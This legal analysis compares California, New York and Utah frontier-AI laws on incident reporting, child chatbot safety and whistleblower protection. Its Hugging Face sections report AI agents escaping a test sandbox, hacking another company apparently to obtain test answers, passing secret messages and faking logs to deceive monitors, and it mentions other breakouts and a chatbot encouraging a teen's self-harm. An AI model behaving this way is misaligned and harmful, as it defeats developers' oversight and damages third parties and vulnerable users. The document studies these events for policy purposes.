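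Companies often run their most capable models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, for months before releasing them to customers. All three texts therefore require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

In California, a company can choose another "reasonable schedule" for its summaries by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the company may request a different schedule, but the office has to agree, and Utah's bill had the same rule. A Californian developer could therefore move to a yearly summary without approval, and the state would have to argue that a year was unreasonable. New York's office could refuse such a change without making that argument.

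The duty requires companies to summarise their assessments, but none of the texts sets a minimum for what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty gives companies an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously. The safety plan offers only limited protection, because the company decides what to promise in it about internal use.

Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest what a company could report to the state in a good summary. OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. If OpenAI had not chosen to publish this, California might have learned of it only from the next summary, because reaching the threshold would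 not in itself have been a critical safety incident.

### Who sees the reports

California exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. New York does the same, although its exemption cites the wrong section for the summaries. The drafters seem to have followed the structure of California's law, which puts the duty to submit summaries among the publication requirements, even though New York's law puts it elsewhere. A court would probably overlook the error.

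HB 286 would have allowed Utah to classify a report as a protected record if the report met the conditions for a claim under the state's existing rules for trade secrets and commercial information. A report with nothing commercially sensitive might have been open to a records request.

The rules on sharing reports within government differ more. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even these officials may receive copies with trade secrets blacked out. SB 53 does not list internal-use summaries among the material the state may pass on, and a separate provision restricts them to staff with "a specific need to know", so the most sensitive information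 about unreleased models may never leave the office that receives it.

New York's office may send both kinds of document to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Utah's bill also allowed both to be shared. Arnold and Llerena think this freedom is essential, because evidence of a threat to national security is of little use to a state agency that cannot act on it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's broad wording, "other governmental entities", seems to allow this.

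From 1 January 2027, California's office must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's first annual report is due a year later and must also include any recommended changes to the act. Utah's would have gone to a legislative committee by 1 November 2027. Because so few companies are covered, an unusual incident could reveal which developer was involved even if the report doesn't name it.

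No figures are available yet on how many incident reports California has received. The state's official listing for the annual report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026. That month Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A low count could mean that companies are failing to report incidents or that almost nothing meets the definition.

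### Federal reporting as a substitute

Each text provides for the possibility that the federal government will set up its own reporting system. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, but if it fails to meet that standard, it violates state law.

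A guidance document can qualify, so a federal standard that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding on a developer that opts for it in California. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

New York has the same arrangement, except that developers using the federal route must send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. In California, the federal standard need not require any report to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services might never learn of some incidents. Utah's bill authorised its office to write rules for "alternate compliance procedures" but gave no details.

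New York's shorter deadline may also make a federal standard harder to accept there, because a federal rule with a 15-day deadline could match California's law but would allow far more time than New York's 72 hours. Neither law lets a developer skip the internal-use summaries by following a federal standard. In both states, substituting a federal standard is a choice made under state law and does not involve federal law overriding state law.

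### Three hypothetical cases

If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, Utah's HB 286 would have required a large developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not require a report, however capable the model. The most likely exception is a model that deceives its developer to copy out its own weights, which could fall under those laws' item on deception.

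Suppose that a developer loses control of a model for several hours, and the model spreads to outside computers before staff shut it down, without injuring anyone. The loss-of-control item does not apply in California or New York. Utah's would have applied only if the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that got through strong defences on its own would probably have qualified, while one that spread through a security gap left open by mistake might not have. The developer would have made that judgement first, and there would have been little outside information with which to challenge it.

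The opposite is true for a developer with, say, $200 million in revenue. If its frontier model escapes control and injures someone, it must report the incident in both California and New York. California State Assembly staff described California's duty as one for "any frontier model developer". Utah's bill would have required nothing from this company, even after a disaster that killed hundreds of people. The difference is partly formal, because the civil penalties for failing to report in California and New York apply only to large developers. Smaller developers do not have to send internal-use summaries in any of the three states.

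### The Hugging Face break-in

The hardest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the AI agents to an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

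About 700 agents took part and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, only California's item on deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena tested the break-in against each part of that item. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They found it arguable that the exception for evaluations did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit this kind of deception. Materially increased catastrophic risk seemed to them the hardest part to establish, because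 so little harm had resulted.

The public broadcaster KQED read the exception differently, reporting in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the statute, because a test of hacking ability does not become a test of deception when the models deceive someone during it.

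State officials decided that the incident was not reportable. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not explain why the law's item on deception did not apply.

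In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local's account of it, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring than escaping a test environment does. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November under other state laws, also alleges that its models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

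The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still hard to apply. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, but a catastrophic risk must also threaten harm on a very large scale. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company arguably demonstrated such a risk, even though this attack did limited damage. OpenAI could answer that, by that reasoning, any improvement in hacking ability would meet the test. The August findings make the case for reporting look stronger than Snow's answer suggested, but no court has ruled on it.

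Once New York's act takes effect, a similar break-in would raise the same dispute there, with less time to resolve it. A developer might also cite the act's territorial limit if the model was unreleased, like the one behind most of OpenAI's agents.

Utah's bill, which had the broadest of the three definitions, would have made it simpler to decide whether the break-in had to be reported. The break-in looks like a loss of control, and for that item the state would not have had to show deception or deal with the exception for evaluations. It would still have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which could be disputed.

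### Near misses

Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to the break-in, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's report on the attorney general's complaint. The complaint also accuses the company of refusing to give details about all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

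Critics of the injury threshold say these are exactly the events a reporting law should reveal. A disaster that kills dozens of people will be in the news whether or not the developer reports it. Near misses are easier to hide, and officials can learn from them what might go wrong while there is still time to prevent it. Arnold and Llerena add that the conditions on deception are backwards, because officials often need a report before they can tell whether a model was deceptive or how dangerous it was. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states resorted to jointly demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

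The main objection to broad triggers is that they would flood small offices with reports of minor events. Utah's item on weights would have required a report when an employee took a brief, harmless look at a restricted file, and cautious lawyers would probably have reported doubtful cases too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and sorting cannot help with incidents that are never reported.

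Even if several companies each had as many incidents as the 80 at OpenAI, the total would be a few hundred, and staff could read that many short statements. Investigating them properly would take expertise that states often lack. Arnold and Llerena suggest reserving urgent, detailed reports for the worst events and collecting the rest periodically, in combined form if necessary. New York is better placed to handle a larger volume because it can charge large developers for the cost of running its office. On balance, the concern about volume supports choosing triggers carefully and using simple forms for minor events, but it does not justify exempting the theft of a frontier model's weights from reporting.

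Broader triggers would still not cover incidents that companies fail to notice. California's 15-day reporting period begins at discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have less to report than a careful one. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. In August OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thought the proposal might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals could struggle with the cost.

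Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of that bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would still require new legislation.

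## What would Utah have required to protect children?

HB 286 would have required the companies behind the largest chatbots to publish and follow a plan for protecting minors, to publish risk summaries before putting a new model into a chatbot, and to notify the state of serious harm. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no counterpart to this part of the bill. California and New York protect children from chatbots through separate laws that cover a different set of companies.

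### Which chatbots and which harms

HB 286 limited these duties to covered chatbots, which are conversational services that have at least one million monthly users and that minors (people under 18) are likely to use. The service need not be aimed at children. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would qualify because teenagers use it for homework. The bill does not specify where the million users must live. Utah has only about 3.5 million people, so counting only users in the state would have left very few services covered.

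The child protection duties applied only to large frontier developers that operated the chatbot themselves, regardless of the size of the chatbot's model. For example, if such a developer offered a frontier model to paying customers and a much smaller one, trained with 10^24 operations, to everyone else, the child protection rules would apply to both models, but the catastrophic risk rules would apply only to the frontier model. That seems sensible, since a model doesn't need frontier capabilities to encourage a lonely teenager to hurt himself.

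A child safety risk is a material and foreseeable risk that the developer's model, in a chatbot the developer runs, will behave towards a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. A child safety incident is an actual occurrence of such behaviour.

The two definitions do not quite match. Only the definition of risk expressly includes death or injury "as a result of self-harm". The definition of an incident also applies to any covered chatbot, not just the developer's own. Read literally, the bill would have required OpenAI to report an incident it discovered in a rival's chatbot, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended.

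### The plan, the summaries and the report

The child protection plan would have covered seven topics. Six came from the plan on catastrophic risk: standards, mitigations, outside assessors, updates, incident response and internal governance. The seventh, a general assessment of risks to minors, replaced that plan's capability thresholds.

The drafters also left out the security of model weights and the internal use of models, which have little to do with children. It is harder to explain why the child protection plan didn't have to describe how the company reviews its test results when deciding whether to release a model, since the plan on catastrophic risk did. A company could have described its child safety tests at length without explaining whether a bad result would delay a launch.

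The company would also have had to publish summaries of its child safety assessments and their results, like those for catastrophic risk, before deploying a new or substantially modified foundation model in its chatbot. If it gave the chatbot a longer memory or a flirtatious persona without changing the model, it would not have had to publish anything new, although such features may affect a teenager more than a new model does. The bill also leaves "deploy" undefined except for frontier models, so a court would probably have given the word its ordinary meaning for smaller ones.

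A company would have had 15 days after discovering a child safety incident to report it to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The bill's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would have applied only to critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control. A company that found its chatbot urging a child towards suicide would therefore have had no duty under the bill to alert the police or the parents that day. But the office could have set up a way for the public to report incidents, so parents would not have had to rely on the company to do it.

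### Judging a chatbot as if it were human

A court cannot examine a chatbot's state of mind, so HB 286 would have had the court consider how the law would judge a human who behaved the same way. The bill did not define recklessness, but in American law, people generally act recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. The bill also did not define "severe emotional distress". That phrase appears in lawsuits over personal harm, where the person suing usually must also prove that the conduct was outrageous. The bill did not require that proof, which might have made its test easier to meet.

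Some cases would have been fairly clear. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot for weeks that she wants to hurt herself. The chatbot encourages her and advises her to hide it from her parents, and she injures herself. A human who had read the same messages and replied in the same way would be at least reckless. If the company argued that the girl, not the chatbot, caused the injury, it would probably fail, because preventing deaths by suicide was a large part of the bill's purpose. The argument would have some support, though, because the definition of an incident did not mention self-harm. If the girl had ignored the chatbot and come to no harm, the company would have had a better case for not reporting, because the test required behaviour that caused injury or severe distress.

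It is more doubtful that an abrupt refusal would qualify. Suppose a 15-year-old boy has talked to a chatbot every evening for months. One night he mentions feeling sad, and the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss that and ends the conversation. He is upset for days. A friend who ended a conversation that way would be unkind, but few people would call the friend reckless, and a few bad days may not amount to severe distress.

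The answer could change if the boy had just written that he was in danger and the chatbot offered no crisis line. It would also depend on which human a court compared the chatbot to. A stranger generally has no legal duty to help, while a school counsellor usually does, and the bill did not specify which comparison applied. This uncertainty would have mattered because refusals are a common safeguard, and a company that made its model refuse more often to reduce one risk could have increased another.

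### Companion apps outside the bill

The bill's largest gap was in companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. Fiefia told the House that 72% of teenagers had used such a chatbot at least once, a figure from the advocacy group Common Sense Media (quoted in Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). But many of these apps come from companies that don't train frontier models. One of the best known, Character.AI, joined Google in settling several lawsuits over chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. Character.AI would probably have fallen below HB 286's thresholds for both computing and revenue.

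The bill also would not have covered a start-up's companion app built on an OpenAI model, because OpenAI would not be operating the chatbot. For chatbots the bill did cover, its test would have included sexual conversations, excessive use and the collection of children's data only if they led to injury or severe distress.

### Adam Raine and the case for the bill

Fiefia opened the committee hearing on 27 January 2026 by describing the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) gives the fullest account of the testimony. Fiefia said that Adam began using a chatbot (ChatGPT) for homework and came to confide in it about depression and thoughts of self-harm. Over several months, Fiefia said, it normalised those thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help and offered to draft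 a suicide note.

Fiefia blamed the death on competition, telling the committee that the company had rushed out the version Adam used so it could keep up with a rival. In the later floor debate, he added that the developers "didn't follow their own safety protocols", according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. He presented all this as fact, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* describes the link between ChatGPT and Adam's death as his family's allegation.

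If Fiefia's account is right, Adam's case supports some parts of HB 286 better than others. ChatGPT would have been a covered chatbot, and OpenAI would have faced a penalty for ignoring its own child protection plan. The company would also have had to publish its child safety assessments before the launch, which might have exposed a rushed test. But the bill would not have stopped OpenAI from launching early after a short assessment, and it would not have required the chatbot to end the conversations or alert Adam's parents. The incident report would have come too late for Adam, though it might have helped officials protect others.

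Most of the other supporters at the hearing also focused on children. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven members of the public who spoke in favour, mostly from parents' and child safety groups, and two who spoke against. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who helped Fiefia present the bill, argued that voluntary promises were not enough because AI companies follow only their financial interests.

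Supporters also cited a poll in which more than 90% of Utah voters backed every component of the bill. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) notes that two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll. Secure AI Project had also helped shape the bill, according to TechBuzz News (2026). The result suggests that the idea was popular, but a poll paid for by a bill's backers shows little about how voters would weigh the bill's drawbacks.

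### Vagueness, speech and age

TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, told the committee that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. It said the combination made several provisions unworkable, according to *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026). But the bill gave each subject its own definitions, plan and summaries, so a company could have handled the two separately. TechNet had a better point about coverage, because the amount of computing used to train a company's largest model is a poor guide to whether its chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old. The combination may also have hurt the bill politically, since President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws makes an exception for child safety, as does a federal bill described in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*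 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

The test's undefined words are open to an objection that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised against New York's chatbot bill. Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued that vague and subjective definitions would leave companies unsure how to comply and discourage useful AI for young people. Vagueness would have done less harm in Utah, because HB 286 did not make the chatbot's behaviour itself a violation. A company that was unsure whether a distressing conversation met the test could have reported it anyway. This would probably have led to many doubtful reports, some containing sensitive details about children.

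Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, said that Fiefia's bills could raise First Amendment problems by controlling what information people can get from AI. He also told the Deseret News that lawmakers were relying on "speculative fears" and a few "unrepresentative users". Fiefia replied to such criticism that HB 286 contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms". His description is accurate, and Frazier's point about information applies much more to Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots. A company could still have argued that requiring it to publish risk assessments was compelled speech. Such a challenge was realistic, since courts had already put Utah's social media rules for children on hold.

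A product with hundreds of millions of users can harm many children even if the harm is very rare, and incident reports are meant for rare cases. Frazier's argument about unrepresentative users is stronger against detailed rules for every conversation than against a duty to look for problems and disclose them.

HB 286 also did not say how a company should find out whether a user was a minor. This is less of a problem for risk assessments, because a company can assess the risks to teenagers in general without checking anyone's identity, which spares adults from handing over documents. It is more of a problem for incident reports, because the 15 days began when the company discovered the incident, and a company that never looked into its users' ages would have discovered fewer incidents.

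### What California and New York have instead

Fiefia told the committee that other states did not require a child protection plan. That was true of their frontier AI laws, but California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), already imposed a related duty. It requires operators to publish details of their protocols for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Both states have since passed much stricter laws for minors.

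| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Suicide protocol; for known minors, reminders every three hours and measures against sexual content; yearly reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed 10 September 2026 | Age assurance, risk assessments, parental alerts, protective default settings, independent audits |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; suicide and self-harm protocol |
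| New York's 2026 law on unsafe features | Signed 28 October 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Ban on twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors; age assurance |
| Utah HB 438 | Failed 5 March 2026 | Reminders, crisis referrals, content limits, parental controls |

California's SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, requires operators to assess risks before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the bill authors' summary in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. A digest of an earlier version, published by CalMatters, gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date. The assessment resembles the one in HB 286, but a change to the chatbot triggers it, so a company could not avoid it by adding a risky feature to an old model.

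California's law also goes well beyond planning and disclosure. An operator must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, and it can be liable if it fails to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including romantic role-play and emotional manipulation. Families can sue over some violations. Independent auditors must check compliance, whereas Fiefia had removed a mandatory audit from his bill before the hearing. HB 286 would have required companies to publish the results of their assessments, while California keeps the audit reports confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

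Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119. In 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed a blunter bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless the companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars chatbots from claiming to be human, flattering a minor, encouraging secrecy or promoting suicide, among other things. They also may not use personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, except limited tools such as customer service bots. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the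 destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

The new laws also treat age very differently from HB 286. SB 243 protects users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives operators a reason not to find out. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 requires operators to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. New York likewise bans the unsafe features until the operator has established by an approved method that the user is an adult. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough, and at least one method must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. These rules address HB 286's problem of undiscovered minors, but they also lead to age checks for adults.

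None of the California and New York laws depends on a company's revenue or how much computing power it has used for training, so they can cover the companion apps that HB 286 would have missed.

### Utah's Companion Chatbot Safety Act

Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, would have filled much of this gap in Utah. It applied to chatbots that simulate relationships or emotions and are "primarily marketed for companionship", according to BillTrack50's *UT HB0438* (2026). That wording would have covered many companion apps but perhaps not ChatGPT, the product in Adam Raine's case.

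The version the House debated required operators to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human. A later substitute changed the interval to three hours, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. Operators also had to block content encouraging suicide or self-harm, refer users in crisis to help, and let parents set time limits or disable access. Fines could reach $2,500 per violation, but an operator that used a state-approved method of checking ages could avoid liability for breaking the rules on minors.

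In January, Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore said the Senate would probably support the chatbot bill because it focused on consumer protection, and he became its Senate sponsor. The House passed it by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 12 on 5 March, the day before the session ended. In September, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the laws of the twelve states that regulated companion chatbots. Utah was not among them and had only a narrower law on chatbots that offer mental health care.

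## Which employees are protected when they report a danger?

Often a state will learn that a developer has ignored its safety plan or kept quiet about an incident only if someone inside the company reports it. SB 53 and HB 286 therefore both bar frontier developers of any size from punishing employees who report certain dangers. New York's RAISE Act has no such section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers more people than SB 53's protections do.

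An early 2025 New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who warned the developer or the attorney general of a substantial risk of "critical harm", whether or not the company had broken any law. Legislators dropped that section before they passed the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the Assembly, said the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). He was largely right, but section 740 of the Labor Law covers only people who work for pay, so it leaves out the unpaid advisers the draft would have protected.

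### Who is covered

California gives special protection to a "covered employee", meaning one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, since the whistleblower provisions count breaches of model weights as critical safety incidents even if they cause only property loss. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only some of its members.

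One reason to limit protection to the people who handle these risks is that they are likely to make the best-informed reports. But that doesn't explain why the law leaves out contractors, whom frontier companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. A draft of SB 53 that California State Assembly staff analysed in 2025 protected contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

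California employees not covered by SB 53 are still protected by section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to employees in every industry who report violations of the law. Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors either, although a contractor who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

Utah's bill covered anyone, not only safety staff, who worked for a frontier developer for pay "under a contract of hire", a phrase that probably excludes independent contractors. New York has the widest coverage. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* expressly includes former employees and individual contractors.

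### What they may report

A covered employee in California may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger can come from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the frontier threshold. Other employees may report only violations of the law, but SB 53 expanded these to include misleading the public about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident and departing from the developer's published plan.

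The word "catastrophic" is the weak point in California's protections. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a covered employee does not meet the threshold if she expects a model to kill 49 people or foresees a huge cyberattack directed by a human. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law that protects whistleblowers without a monetary threshold. She also argues that employees must show more than a good-faith belief. This objection seems overstated. The statute requires "reasonable cause to believe", a common standard that the Institute considers friendly to whistleblowers, so an employee can be wrong about the danger and keep her protection. But she must still have reasonable cause to believe in a disaster of a particular size and kind, and few people could estimate how many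 deaths a new model might cause.

Neither Utah's bill nor New York's law has such a threshold. Utah's bill would have protected reports of any specific and substantial threat to public health or safety or to the health or safety of a minor, as well as reports of violations of the bill's own duties. An engineer who saw a chatbot encouraging one child to hurt himself could have reported it without having to estimate how many people might be harmed.

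In New York, an employee may report anything she reasonably believes violates a law, rule or regulation, or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The first half of that rule dates only from January 2022. Before then, courts routinely dismissed claims if the violation did not specifically endanger public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. The change matters for AI because a company can break its safety plan, for example by skipping a promised test, without creating an identifiable danger.

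### Where they may take a report

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. "Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, because the California Legislature told the same official to send it yearly figures on these reports, though Luskin finds it unclear whether the term means the state or federal official. Whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" is less certain.

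The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there. An employee can still report a violation of the law to that office, because section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency. To be protected when warning about a catastrophic danger that involves no violation, an employee has to go elsewhere, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on such a warning.

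New York's list of recipients is longer and includes members of Congress, state legislators, courts, regulators and the police. The catch is that an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence;
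- the practice could endanger a minor's welfare;
- she reasonably believes that someone would be physically harmed; or
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

These exceptions would cover many of the worst cases. In the others, the employee has to identify herself to her boss before reporting to the state, which neither California nor Utah requires.

Utah's bill had the shortest list of protected ways to report a danger. It protected reports outside the company only if they were made in writing to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, under procedures that the office would first have had to adopt by rule. An employee who telephoned the FBI, or wrote to the Utah attorney general, who would have enforced the bill, would have gained no protection from it. An employee reporting inside the company had to use an "internal reporting process established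 by the frontier developer", so telling her manager informally might not have counted. The bill did not require smaller developers to set up such a process.

HB 286 offered whistleblowers more confidentiality than SB 53 does. It barred Utah's office from disclosing anything likely to reveal who had made a report, except to a grand jury or in a criminal investigation. California exempts whistleblower reports from its public records law but does not guarantee confidentiality to an employee who contacts the attorney general. None of the three states' rules expressly protects someone who goes to the press.

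### Anonymous channels and gagging contracts

California and Utah gave large frontier developers almost the same duty to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee accuses. Neither text explains how a company can send updates to someone whose name it doesn't know, though a message box that the employee opens with a case number would probably work.

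The quarterly rule may be the most useful part, since it stops a middle manager from suppressing a complaint. But employees who complain anonymously can be easy to identify in California, where the company only has to open the channel to covered employees, whereas Utah's channel was for every employee. If eight people work on biological risks and one of them complains about a biological test, the company can guess who it was, and SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to find out.

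The Institute for Law & AI found another gap in SB 53. An employee may use the reporting channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause for her concern. An employee who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim if her identity comes out. Utah's bill avoided this problem by protecting any report made through the company's internal process, unless the employee knew the report was false or frivolous or was reckless about whether it was.

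SB 53 and HB 286 also bar companies from using confidentiality or severance agreements to keep staff from talking to the authorities. SB 53 forbids any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. For other employees, California's general law bans such rules, regulations and policies but does not mention contracts, so it is open to dispute whether the ban covers an individual agreement. Utah's ban included contracts and applied to all employees, but only for reports to the few recipients that the bill recognised.

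Section 740 doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or expressly ban contracts that stop employees from speaking out. According to Kaufman Dolowich's *New York Legislature Approves Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026), the legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would stop employers from using contracts to waive rights under the Labor Law, if Governor Hochul signs it.

### What an employee must prove

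Companies accused of retaliation rarely admit it and usually give another reason, such as poor performance or layoffs, so the outcome often depends on who has to prove what.

In California, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without her report. The same rule applies to ordinary whistleblower claims, not just those involving AI. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows the same wording in section 1102.6, which governs claims under section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must apply section 1102.6 instead of an older federal test, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities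 2025 Edition* (2025) concludes that the ruling made such claims harder for employers to defend.

Utah's bill required the employee to prove that the company acted "because" of her report, and the burden of proof never shifted to the company. Suppose an engineer files a report in March and loses her job in May, when the company lays off a tenth of its staff. If the evidence suggests that the report played some part, but it is unclear whether she would have been laid off anyway, she should win in California and would probably have lost in Utah.

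New York's protection falls between Utah's and California's. Under section 740, the company has a defence if it acted on grounds other than the report, but the section does not raise the standard of proof the company must meet.

### What an employee can win

SB 53's own section mentions only court orders and legal fees. A judge can issue a temporary order once there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rule, and must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence. An appeal by the company does not automatically suspend the order.

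Lawyers disagree about whether employees protected by SB 53 can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and fees, while Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes injunctions as additional to the relief available under existing law. Mayer Brown's reading fits the text better, because SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with those of other state laws. An employee who reports a violation can therefore also sue for damages under section 1102.5.

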